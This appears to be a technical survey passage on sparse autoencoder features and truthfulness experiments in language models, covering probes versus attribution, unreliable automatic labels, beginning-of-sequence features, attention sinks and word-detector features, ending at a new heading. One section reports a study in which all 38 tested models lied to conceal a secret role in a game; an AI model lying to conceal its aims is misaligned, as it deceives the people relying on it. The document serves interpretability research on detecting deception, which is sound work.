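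*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares probe and gradient rankings of features on true/false statements under a deceptive prompt. Ablating features near the top of both rankings flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements with 16 features and 27% with 54. Ablating the same number of features that only the probe ranked highly flipped about 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. Gradients helped find features that affect the answer. But in a count over 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The paper concludes that the features control the output but that ablating them does not restore honesty. The features may do little more than promote the answer "True".

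Highly ranked features may also just encode the option letter. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) checks this by giving a model each letter from A to D on its own, listing the features that fire, and removing them from the set before ablating it. On average, 99.7% of the effect remained, which suggests that it depends little on features that fire on a letter. The list would miss features that fire elsewhere and raise the logit of a letter, so it is also necessary to check which tokens each feature promotes.

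### How far activation scores predict interventions

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how well scores based on activations predict the effects of interventions. They used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with an SAE at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks covered factual recall (such as a country's capital), words and letters, patterns in the prompt, and arithmetic, but not truthfulness. They selected features on 7,063 prompts, then measured how interventions changed the log probability of the correct answer on 1,755 others.

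Guo and colleagues chose the features for most of the comparisons using FDFI, which scores how much each feature contributes to predicting the output from activations, allowing for correlations between features. They then fitted a linear probe to each feature's direction at the final token and compared the change the probe implied with the gradient estimate. The comparisons covered 756 feature–task pairs under zero ablation.

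In 548 of these pairs, the gradient estimate of the ablation effect was non-negligible (more than 0.001 standard deviations of the output). In 213 of the 548, or 39%, the feature never fired at the final token. A probe that reads only that token predicts that ablating such a feature changes nothing, but ablation alters activations at earlier tokens, and attention carries the change forward. Of the 213 pairs, 197 came from the two Gemma models (67 and 130), 15 from GPT-2 and one from Llama. Guo and colleagues designed this breakdown after seeing their main results.

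They also ablated the features one at a time. Among the cases with a nonzero effect, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97%, depending on the model. The probe had the right sign in only 17% to 35%, partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. For steering, the gradient estimate worked well for small steps and fairly well up to a feature's maximum activation. At five times that maximum, it was off by more than half its size for 65% to 74% of the FDFI-selected pairs.

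Averaging over positions cut the share of pairs in which the probe ignored the edit from 9–53% to at most 2%, but the averaged probes still overstated effects and got the direction wrong in 16–54% of cases. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that two models can give the same outputs on every observed prompt and still respond differently to an edit that moves activations in a direction those prompts never produced. No score computed only from the observed activations and outputs can distinguish the two.

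Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and number of tokens, and compared prompts only within groups. When they pooled all the prompts of a task instead, differences between groups made up a median of 63% to 82% of the probe's coefficient. In truthfulness experiments, a probe fitted to true and false answers of different lengths could likewise reflect the difference in length.

On new prompts, feature sets chosen by attribution also had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or the probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task, and larger effects than those chosen by difference in means in 24 of the 28. This is a good reason to compute attribution before an ablation experiment, but it does not show that the chosen features are semantic. The study never edited the first position, so it did not test BOS features.

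### Automatic labels

To label a feature automatically, a program searches a large collection of text for the excerpts where the feature is most active. It gives some of them to a language model, along with the tokens on which the feature fired and often the activation values, and prompts it for a short description of the pattern. This works well when the excerpts have one obvious thing in common, but if they have several, the label may describe the wrong one.

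Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, gives one feature both a semantic label, "statements related to truthfulness", and a lexical one, "occurrences of the word 'truth'". The page also lists the tokens whose logits the feature raises most, including "fulness", "fully", "seeker", "serum" and "telling". Most of these can follow "truth" to form a familiar word or phrase, such as "truthfulness" or "truth serum". This favours the lexical label, though only testing the feature on texts that express truthfulness without the word "truth" could settle which label is right.

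Labels that agree can be just as uninformative. On another Neuronpedia page, for a GPT-2 feature, both labels include the phrase "the concept of truth". Different language models wrote them using the same method, and neither label specifies whether the feature fires on the word or the concept. If every top excerpt contains the word "truth" in a passage about truth, the word and the concept explain the excerpts equally well. A list of top excerpts is unlikely to include cases that would distinguish the two explanations.

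Position is even harder to see, because an excerpt usually doesn't show how far into the input it begins. A Neuronpedia page for a feature in Llama 3.1 8B has two labels, one for "the" and one for the first token of a sentence. A feature for "The" at the start of a sentence would fit both sets of excerpts. But the feature is active on only 0.059% of tokens, according to the page, or about one in 1,700. Roughly one word in twenty in ordinary English is "the", and sentence openings are about as common, so either label would cover dozens of times more tokens than the feature fires on. Comparing a label with the feature's firing rate is a quick way to find labels that are far too broad.

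A label can also describe the topic of a text, while the experimenter needs to know what the model is doing. DeLeeuw and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model secretly leads one faction and does better by lying about it. All 38 models they tried lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Of the features expected to activate, only "secrecy in interactions" did so reliably.

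DeLeeuw and colleagues then turned more than 100 features labelled as related to deception up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, and none of the changes stopped the lying. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. They suggest that the labels may be wrong, or that deception is spread over many features. Another possibility is that the features respond to talk about deception. One of the lies, "I am a Snail", contains no word to do with lying, so such features might not respond to it. The study is small and preliminary, and it describes the features as inactive without giving firing rates, so it gives more reason to doubt these labels than to doubt that deception features exist.

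### Keeping a record of each candidate

Most of the evidence about shortcuts is available before pooling and is easy to save. For example, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* measures the share of a feature's total activation that falls on the 30 tokens with the highest mean activation. This share exceeded one half for 30% to 78% of the top-ranked features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A high share suggests a lexical shortcut but doesn't prove one, because a semantic feature can also have a high share if the texts always express its meaning in the same few words.

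1. Save each feature's activation at every token, with the token and its position. Score the BOS token separately from the rest of the text.

2. Set aside questions for the later tests. On the others, compute an activation score and an attribution score, comparing answers of similar length and with similar numbers of negations. Among thousands of features, some will score well by chance.

3. For each candidate, record what share of its activation falls on the BOS token, on the last token and on its 30 strongest tokens. Add the list of tokens whose logits it raises most.

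4. Read excerpts from the whole range of activations, including some where the feature is silent, before looking at the automatic label.

5. Rewrite the label as a prediction that could fail. "Debunking" becomes "fires on 'no study has ever found this' and stays silent on 'the Greek myth of Orpheus'".

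## Features that fire on the beginning-of-sequence token

A candidate feature sometimes has nearly all of its activation on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which is the same in every prompt. Such a feature can still rank highly and change the truthfulness score when ablated, because language models process the first position in an unusual way.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

In each attention head, a token spreads its attention over itself and the tokens before it. The head compares a query vector $q_t$ at the current token with a key vector $k_j$ at each token it can see, and a function called softmax turns the results into weights:

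$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d}}}.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head then adds up a third set of vectors, the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its attention weight. The weights sum to one, so the head must distribute all of its attention even when no token is relevant. Trained models mostly put this spare attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the first token sometimes receives 20–50% of all attention.

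The residual stream at the first position also has a few entries that are often larger than normal by several orders of magnitude. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the origin of these "massive activations" in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and the attention step there amounts to multiplication by a fixed matrix. In the early layers, this turns the vector towards a particular direction $s$. One or two multi-layer perceptrons then amplify whatever lies along that direction. For a handful of entries, their output is roughly

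$$\lambda\,(s \cdot \tilde{x})^2,$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the vector after rescaling to a standard length and $\lambda$ is very large. The middle layers add comparatively little to those entries, so the huge values stay in the residual stream until a layer near the end cancels them.

Almost any token produces massive activations when it comes first. Sun and colleagues tested every token in the vocabulary of Llama 3 8B at position zero, and 127,956 of the 128,256 produced them. The same tokens rarely do so later in a text. Full stops and newlines are exceptions, because in early layers they also attend mostly to themselves.

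The rescaling before each attention step links the few huge entries in the first token's vector to the attention that token receives. These entries dominate the vector's length, so rescaling leaves the others close to zero, and the key at that position is nearly the same in every text. Attention heads can learn queries that match this key by default.

Researchers disagree about how far sinks depend on massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes sinks to amplification at one layer rather than to softmax. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch to test such claims. Extra normalisation cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of how common sinks are fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. Sinks therefore don't require massive activations, even if the two occur together in most released models. When each head had a gate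 that could reduce its output depending on the context, the measure fell to 6.4% and the model predicted text just as well. This fits the idea that heads attend to the first token because they have no other way to reduce their output to near zero.

### One activation for every prompt

The vector at position zero starts as the embedding of the BOS token, which is the same in every prompt. In each layer, attention at that position draws only on that position, and the multi-layer perceptron processes each position separately. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) also observes that other tokens never update the first one. The vector is therefore the same across prompts at every layer.

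An SAE computes its features from that vector alone, so the activation of feature $i$ on the BOS token is a constant:

$$a_{0,i} = c_i \quad \text{for every prompt.}$$

A constant has no mutual information with any label.

The same argument applies to any opening that all the prompts share. If an experimenter puts the same instructions and worked examples before every question, every activation in that opening is constant across prompts. Without a BOS token, position zero holds the first word of the prompt, and activations there can depend only on that word.

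*BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites work arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. If attention is causal and the BOS token is fixed, a sink on that token cannot encode information about the particular input, but it could encode something that helps the model on all inputs. Sinks at later positions, such as parts of an image, could hold information about what came before them.

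### Why ablation still changes the score

Ablating a BOS feature replaces one constant vector with another. The effect on later tokens still varies because each has its own query and attends to the first position to a different degree.

Suppose the ablation lowers the score between a token's query and the BOS key by 1. If the token's attention weight on BOS was $\alpha$, the new weight is

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha\,e^{-1}}{1-\alpha+\alpha\,e^{-1}}.$$

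A token with a weight of 0.60 on BOS now has a weight of 0.36. Its weights on the other tokens grow by 61% to make up the difference, so the head passes on much more from them. For a token that had a weight of only 0.10 on BOS, the other weights grow by 7%. In a real model, the change in score would also differ from token to token. The same edit can therefore disturb one answer more than the other and move the truthfulness margin by different amounts on different questions, without removing any information about the questions.

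*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) proposes a way to look for such effects in the weights. For each attention head, the method computes how much a feature's decoder direction changes the key at the position where the feature fires, and so how strongly later tokens attend there. The paper points out that a feature can have a precise role in directing attention without corresponding to any recognisable word. A label based on the words where the feature fires will miss this role.

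Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as acting like implicit model parameters. On this view, ablating a BOS feature is more like changing a model weight than deleting something the model has computed about a question.

Including the BOS token in an SAE's training data creates a further complication. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten models. In most of the models, massive activations caused a single direction to account for over 90% of the variance in activations. The SAEs often reconstructed this direction from dozens of partly aligned features whose other components cancelled out.

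For example, two features might have decoder directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 100. Together they contribute (120, 0). Ablating the second feature leaves (60, 80), which halves the first component and raises the second from 0 to 80. Delisle and Tan tested whether such uncancelled components cause the damage from ablation. For the 50 most important features in each of four models, they removed only the part of each feature's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88–100% of the average harm from removing the whole feature.

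In a Llama SAE, 62 features fired almost exclusively on the BOS token. Only 3% of them had a close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, so they reflect the SAE's training run more than the model. In the Llama models, features aligned with the dominant direction accounted for a smaller share of the total ablation damage than in the worst-affected models. Delisle and Tan attribute this to Llama's massive activations being concentrated on the BOS token. Ablating a feature that fires only on BOS can therefore cause considerable damage, but does not necessarily do so.

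### How averaging turns a constant into a signal

Suppose a feature has an activation of 60 on the BOS token and zero on every other token. Its mean activation over a text of $T$ tokens, including BOS, is $60/T$. If every false answer's text had 12 tokens and every true answer's had 15, the means would be 5.0 and 4.0. The mean would then separate false answers from true ones perfectly, although the feature's activation on the BOS token is the same in both.

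True answers in TruthfulQA are slightly longer on average, so length is a weak cue to truth in this benchmark. Even a small difference in a beginning-of-sequence feature's mean activation between true and false answers can matter, because experimenters often rescale each feature before fitting a probe. The probe would then use the feature as an inverse measure of length.

Using the maximum activation removes the dependence on length but can hide a useful feature. If a feature fires at 60 on BOS and at 2 on corrections of false beliefs, its maximum is 60 for every text, so the ranking discards it.

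Averaging over only the tokens where the feature is active can give a lower score to the text with more corrections. If the feature's activation is 60 on the BOS token and 2 on each correction token, a text with one correction token averages $(60+2)/2 = 31$, and a text with four averages $(60+8)/5 = 13.6$. Without the BOS token, both averages are 2, and the sums are 2 and 8.

### The coffee-and-coffins study

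Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*) found features like this while checking how well Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet carry over to an open model. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the 32 residual-stream SAEs of *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), one per layer, with 32,768 features each. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the feature labels using Neuronpedia's automatic method. Ronge and colleagues relied mostly on examples and did not try to estimate how common each problem is.

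The first feature examined, a layer 18 feature labelled as mentions of coffee, matched its label. It fired on "coffee" and "espresso" in English and on the corresponding words in German and Japanese. Across sentences sorted into four levels of relevance to coffee, its activation rose with each level. Steering with a coefficient of 2 made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. With a coefficient of −2, the model stopped naming coffee as the part of a Swedish breakfast that comes from Brazil.

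A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the token "coff", so it fired on both "coffee shop" and "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unsteered model wrote about a coffin, and after steering with −20 it wrote "casket" instead. The steering effect therefore matched where the feature fired, but neither matched the label. A supposed Morocco feature similarly fired on "morsel" and "morals".

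Other labels were wrong in less obvious ways. A feature labelled as references to drinks did not fire on "coffee" alone but fired after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison. Three features in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee", yet they fired on different words and had different effects. Some features, including one supposedly about climate change, fired on more than 90% of all tokens.

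Steering could also produce a related concept instead of the intended one. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for the effects of coffee on health produced coffee at a coefficient of 5 but tea at 6.

Ronge and colleagues also list eight features that reach their maximum activation only on the BOS token, which marks the beginning of a text in Llama 3.1.

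| Layer | Subject of the label | Activation on BOS |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | The word "this" | 245 |
| 1 | HTML or CSS | 244 |
| 10 | Form fields and placeholders | 140 |
| 10 | Years and historical events | 123.5 |
| 20 | Money and finance | 156 |
| 20 | Weight loss and body shaping | 100.5 |
| 30 | Guidance in education | 140 |
| 30 | Skincare and well-being | 131 |

No label in the list mentions the start of a text. A label can also mention the BOS token when the feature does not seem to fire on it. For example, Neuronpedia has a page for a feature labelled as the presence of the beginning delimiter, but the page lists no known activations and gives a firing rate of 0.001%. The label may come from the tokens whose logits the feature raises, which include BOS. Searching the labels for mentions of BOS is therefore not a reliable way to find features that fire on it.

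### What successful steering implies

Ronge and colleagues report that in many cases they could steer the model in line with a feature's label despite the large BOS activations, although the model's behaviour seemed somewhat more erratic than with other features. They give two examples, both with a coefficient of −10. Given the prompt "The biggest event this week is", the model wrote about a Federal Reserve meeting both with and without steering on the money feature, but the steered text left out the percentages and most of the financial detail. Given the prompt "My goal for this year is", steering on the weight-loss feature changed the goal from getting back in shape to reading 50 books.

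The large BOS activations come from the encoder, whereas steering tests the decoder direction. A feature can therefore activate strongly on BOS even if steering with its decoder direction has a recognisable effect on ordinary text.

The paper's main text describes steering as multiplying the feature's own output by the coefficient, while its appendix describes multiplying the feature vector by the coefficient. Under the appendix's version, a coefficient of −10 lowers the money feature's activation on the BOS token by about 6%, from 156 to 146. At an ordinary token where the feature was inactive, the same edit takes it from 0 to −10, so most of the effect probably comes from ordinary text. Under the main text's version, adding −10 times the feature's output would take the BOS activation from 156 to −1,404 and leave inactive tokens unchanged. Anyone repeating the experiment should state which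 formula they use and at which positions they apply it.

The examples are also limited evidence that the labels are right. Many goals for a year are plausible, so nearly any disturbance might lead the model to a different one, much as weak steering towards tennis led to soccer. A direction that suppresses digits and percent signs could have changed the financial text in the same way without representing money. Ruling out these explanations would require many prompts and random seeds, and control features steered with the same strength.

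A large activation on the beginning-of-sequence token is not a good reason to discard a candidate feature, because the feature's weaker activity on other tokens may be informative.

A feature that fires on only one kind of token doesn't necessarily affect the model's output. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small language models on artificial grammars and found a feature that fired only on adjectives. Setting it to values across its whole range had essentially no visible effect on the proportion of adjectives in the output. A BOS feature, by contrast, can have a large effect even though its firing carries no information.

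### Whether SAE training includes the BOS token

The main public suites leave BOS activations out of training. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) excluded BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens when training its SAEs on Gemma 2. Zhengfu He and colleagues put the BOS token at the start of each document so that the model would process the text normally, then dropped its activations from the training data. Recent work on Gemma-2-2B, including *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), follows the same practice.

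The large activations on the BOS token are probably a side effect of applying an SAE to a vector unlike any in its training data. Ronge and colleagues write that such activations are to be expected, because all the training texts include the token. The texts do include it, but the Llama Scope SAEs were never trained to reconstruct its vector.

Many features might fire on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, whatever they respond to elsewhere, if its vector is much longer than those of ordinary tokens. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$ in size. Suppose the BOS vector has a length of 1,000 and an ordinary token's vector has a length of 20 (invented figures). A random encoder direction of length 1 would then typically give a value of around 16 in size on BOS and 0.3 on the ordinary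 token. About half of these values would be positive, and the positive values on BOS could easily exceed the feature's threshold.

Excluding the BOS token from SAE training does not keep it from affecting later experiments. An SAE run over the whole prompt still returns activations for the BOS token, and an ablation at every position will use them. Replacing the BOS vector with its reconstruction is particularly risky, because the SAE was not trained to reconstruct that vector.

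### Checks for a BOS feature

The experimenter can recompute each candidate feature's score without the BOS token or any opening that all the prompts share, so that a feature that fires only on BOS scores zero. Finding BOS by its token ID is safer than finding it by its index, because software that pads short prompts on the left moves BOS away from index zero.

Excluding the first position is not enough in some models. Delisle and Tan found that doing so reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The experimenter should therefore measure the length of the residual vector at every position and look for other outliers, starting with full stops and newlines.

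**Ablate at the first position only, then everywhere else.** The invented figures below are average changes in the truthfulness margin for three features.

| Feature | BOS only | All other tokens | Every token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | −0.45 | 0.00 | −0.45 |
| B | −0.02 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| C | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.62 |

Feature A's whole effect comes from a constant. Feature B may also have a large activation on BOS, but that activation has little effect. For feature C, only the −0.30 can count towards a claim about truth, and it needs the same further tests as B. The two partial effects may not add up to the total, because the disturbance at BOS changes how later tokens attend to the rest of the text.

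The effect of ablating a feature to its average depends on which tokens are averaged. On the BOS token, the feature has the same activation in every prompt, so replacing it with the average at that position changes nothing. The experimenter might instead average over all tokens. If the feature's activation is 60 on BOS and 0 on the 11 other tokens, that average is 5. Ablation then lowers the activation on BOS from 60 to 5, which is nearly as drastic as zero ablation, and raises it from 0 to 5 on every other token.

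An experimenter can test such a feature by removing the BOS token. If the feature's activation moves to the new first token, the feature responds to the position or to the massive activation there. If the activation disappears, the feature may depend on the BOS token itself. The first outcome should be fairly common, because almost any token produces massive activations at position zero. Removing BOS can also make the model perform worse, so each ablation needs a new baseline without the token.

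One test is to insert text unrelated to truth or error between the BOS token and the question. The activation on BOS must stay the same apart from rounding, and any larger change is probably due to a mistake in the code. With 20 extra tokens, the mean of the feature with activation 60 on BOS falls from 5.0 to 1.9 on the short text and from 4.0 to 1.7 on the long one. Adding three tokens to only the short text makes the two means equal. A feature that responds to corrections of false beliefs should still fire on the same words at about the same strength after the added text shifts their positions.

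Comparing a feature's decoder direction with the dominant direction matters most for SAEs whose training included BOS. Delisle and Tan square the cosine between the two directions. Features with values below 0.01 had matches in other training runs at the normal rate, while those in a middle range above it almost never did. Leaving aligned features out of the importance ranking made the top features much more reproducible without retraining the SAE.

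## Features that detect a single word

A single-word detector, unlike a feature that fires only on the BOS token, can carry information about which answer is true, because some words are more common in true answers than in false ones. Its decoder direction often raises the logit of its own word, so ablating the detector can also change the model's answer.

### Why sparse autoencoders learn word detectors

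An SAE learns to minimise the average reconstruction error over all the tokens in its training text, so frequent tokens count for more. Suppose one token in 50 is a common word and one in 10,000 belongs to a correction of a false belief. A feature that lowers the squared error by one unit on each occurrence of the word reduces the total error 200 times as much as a feature that lowers it by one unit on each token in a correction.

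The current token also accounts for much of the vector the SAE has to reconstruct, since the residual stream starts as that token's embedding. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found that the last three tokens of a text were generally enough to approximate an activation in GPT-2 Small, even in its later layers. They also found that in RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for that model, more frequent tokens had smaller reconstruction errors and activated fewer features, as one would expect if common tokens have features of their own.

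Dooms and Wilhelm ran single tokens through the model directly after BOS to find out how many features respond to tokens in isolation. In layer 8, 76% of the features fired on at least one token. They then used these responses to predict which tokens activate each feature in general. The top token matched for 39% of these features, and at least one token matched for 66%. A minority of the layer's features fired on none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features looked more semantic on inspection. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35–45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. In larger SAEs, each feature responds to fewer tokens.

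Word detectors can have labels that make them sound relevant to truth. A Neuronpedia page describes a layer 0 feature in GPT-2 Small as firing on the word "True" in fact-checking or claims of veracity. But the feature's SAE reads the residual stream before the first attention step moves any information between positions, so its activation can depend only on the token and its position. It cannot distinguish "True" in a fact-check from "True" in a true/false quiz. Its decoder direction raises the logits of both "True" (3.69 on the page's scale) and "False" (2.53).

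### Gap ratio and lexical purity

Cho and colleagues searched for single-word detectors among 3.9 million features from six models. For each feature, they took the 20 tokens with the highest activations and computed two numbers. The gap ratio compares the highest activation $v_1$ with the second highest $v_2$. Lexical purity is the share of the 20 places that the most common word $t$ occupies, ignoring capitals and leading spaces:

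$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}, \qquad \text{purity} = \max_t \frac{|\{i : t_i = t\}|}{20}.$$

Suppose a feature's highest activation is 10.0 on "myth" and its second highest is 6.5 on "Myth", and these two spellings fill 13 of the 20 places. The gap is $(10.0-6.5)/10.0 = 0.35$ and the purity is $13/20 = 0.65$. Cho and colleagues counted a feature as a single-token feature if its gap was at least 0.3, its purity was at least 0.6, and its top token was a complete word, which they recognised by a leading space, so this feature would pass. A published example for "triangle" has a gap of 0.51 and a purity of 0.91. Since 0.91 is not a multiple of 1/20, the actual calculation must have differed somewhat from the stated formula.

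These criteria miss many word detectors. A feature that fires equally strongly on "No" and "no" has a gap of zero and fails, even though it detects a single word. The leading-space rule excludes "No" at the start of a line, where an answer often begins. In GPT-2 Small, 4,227 features met the two numerical thresholds, but only 364 also met the leading-space rule. A simpler test for a truthfulness experiment is to add up a candidate's activation over the whole dataset and record the share that falls on the most common word, counting all its spellings together. If the total is 400 and 360 of it falls on "no", the share is 0.9.

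The published prevalence figures are 1.48% for GPT-2 Small, 0.47% for Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% for Gemma-2-9B. The figure is close to zero for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, which have Llama Scope SAEs. The GPT-2 figure is the total of 364 features found across all twelve layers, divided by the 24,576 features in one layer. Those 364 features are 0.12% of the features in all twelve layers.

Of the 364 features that meet the criteria, 331 (91%) are in layer 0. The SAE there is applied to the residual stream before any attention, so all 24,576 of its features can depend only on the token and its position. Those that don't meet the criteria presumably respond to several words or to word fragments. In layer 8 only one feature meets the criteria, although Dooms and Wilhelm found that 76% of the features in that layer fire on isolated tokens. A feature that fails the gap and purity test may therefore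 still be lexical. For example, one that fires on "no", "not" and "never" would fail on purity.

The near-zero result for Llama Scope depends on the search method. Cho and colleagues explain that a conversion step in these SAEs alters the activations, so for their causal experiments they used a second method based on weights. It compares each feature's decoder direction with the embedding of every token and selects features that are much closer to one token than to the next closest. This method found 2,872 single-token features in the Llama SAEs, or 0.27%. However, it only accepts features whose gap between the two closest tokens is in the top 1% for their layer, so it cannot select more than about 1% of the features in any layer. Most of the SAE designs tried on one Gemma layer scored 0.92–0.99%, close to this limit, so their similar scores don't show that they learn equally many single-token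 features. The second method was also used for the Gemma layer counts, where no layer held more than 6% of the total. The contrast with GPT-2's layer 0 may partly come from the change of method.

In GPT-2 Small, the Neuronpedia label contains the feature's top token for 64% of single-token features and 8% of other features. An experimenter who searches the labels for a word would therefore miss about a third of the single-token features, even though these are the clear cases. The decoder direction is more informative. The token whose logit it raises most is also the token that activates the feature most strongly for 89% of single-token features and 12% of the others.

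### The effect of ablating a word detector

Cho and colleagues ran the ablations on 4,096 web-text sequences of 128 tokens. They set each single-token feature to zero wherever it was active and recorded the change in the logit of its token. As controls, they ablated other features from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two of that feature's. Ablating the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls in 178 of 208 layers, after correction for the number of tests.

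| Model | SAE family | Significant layers | Median logit change | Rank recovered |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
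| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

BatchTopK SAEs keep only the largest activations across a batch of tokens. The last column gives the share of features whose token kept roughly its place in the ranking of possible next tokens, as read from the layer of the ablation. (The criterion is that the rank number no more than doubles.)

Most of the median changes are tiny. A fall of 0.005 in a token's logit lowers its odds by half a percent. The averages are larger because some features have strong effects. In Gemma-2-2B's Gemma Scope SAEs, the average change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. The average also varied by type of word. It was −0.063 for detectors of ordinary nouns, −0.220 for detectors of function words such as "the" or "no", and −0.522 for detectors of numbers.

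In the Gemma models, late-layer ablations had the largest effect on the output, while early-layer ablations disrupted later layers more. In Llama, by contrast, layer 1 ablations had the largest effect, lowering the logit by 1.83 on average. But some of this drop has little to do with detecting words, since ablating other features in that layer with the most similar decoder directions lowered the logit by 1.32 on average.

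Cho and colleagues conclude that a feature's causal role depends on the SAE family. In their account, Llama Scope features appear redundant because the token nearly always keeps its rank. The table gives reasons for caution. Llama-3.1-8B has by far the largest median fall in logits but also the highest recovery of rank, so the two measures give conflicting evidence of how much its features matter. DeepSeek-R1-8B uses SAEs from the same family, yet its median fall is more than 100 times smaller. The study also tested Llama Scope and Gemma Scope on different base models, so differences between the families could be due to the models.

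Comparisons within one model are stronger evidence that the choice of SAE matters. In layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the feature for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with a Gemma Scope SAE and by 2.72 with a BatchTopK SAE. In layer 1 of the same model, the average change was −0.152 with SAEs that allowed 25 active features per token and −0.036 with otherwise similar SAEs that allowed 100. Researchers who measure a truthfulness effect with one SAE therefore need to repeat the ablation with another before assuming the effect holds there.

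### From a word to a truthfulness score

These ablations do not directly measure the effect on an answer. If a feature fires on the word itself, the word's next-token logit at that position shows how strongly the model predicts an immediate repetition. A truthfulness test usually depends on the logit of "No" before the answer has begun. A feature for "No" can affect this logit if it is active at the last token of the prompt, as features that help to predict a word may be. It can also fire on "No" earlier in the prompt, for example in the instruction "Answer Yes or No", and attention can carry the effect forward. Steering with the feature can change the logit even if the feature is active in neither place.

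Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.30 as the first word of its answer, and ablating the feature lowers the logit of "No" by 0.5 and leaves all other logits unchanged. The new probability is

$$p' = \frac{0.30\,e^{-0.5}}{0.70 + 0.30\,e^{-0.5}} = \frac{0.182}{0.882} \approx 0.21.$$

The margin of "No" over "Yes" falls by 0.5, whatever the probability of "Yes". The truthfulness margin therefore falls by 0.5 on every question whose true answer starts with "No" and rises by the same amount when the true answer starts with "Yes". Scoring whole answers by log probability gives the same result if the later words don't change. The log probability of "No" falls by 0.37 and that of "Yes" rises by 0.13, because the probabilities must still add up to one.

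In a test of 200 questions where "No" is the true answer to 160, the average margin changes by

$$\frac{160 \times (-0.5) + 40 \times 0.5}{200} = -0.30.$$

If the true answer leads by less than 0.5 on 30 of the "No" questions and trails by less than 0.5 on 10 of the "Yes" questions, the model now gets those 30 wrong and those 10 right, and overall accuracy falls by 10 percentage points. An experimenter who sees only the two averages might report that the feature supports truthful answers. With 100 questions of each kind, the average change in the margin would be zero. True answers in TruthfulQA contain more negation than false ones, and this imbalance makes the mistake more likely.

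A drop of 0.5 is much larger than the typical effect in the ablation study, where the average for function words was 0.22, but it is plausible for a single feature. In layer 39 of Gemma-2-9B, the single-token features lowered their tokens' logits by 0.62 on average.

If a feature raises the logits of both possible answers, only the difference between the two increases affects the margin. The "True" feature on Neuronpedia raises "True" by 1.16 more than "False" on the page's scale. If this direct effect dominates, ablating the feature at the answer position in a true/false test should shift the margin toward "False", whether the statement is true or false. A feature that raised both logits equally would change both words' probabilities but not the margin.

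An experimenter can estimate how much a feature favors the word "No" in general by using yes/no questions that involve no common misconception, such as whether a short passage mentions a dog. Suppose ablating the feature lowers the margin of "No" over "Yes" by 0.5 on these questions and by 0.8 on questions about misconceptions. Only the remaining 0.3 could be specific to misconceptions, and even that may reflect higher activation. If the feature is 1.6 times as active on the misconception questions, the same effect per unit of activation accounts for all of the 0.8. Recording the activation at the answer position alongside each margin lets the experimenter check for this.

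### Disagreement over the word "semantic"

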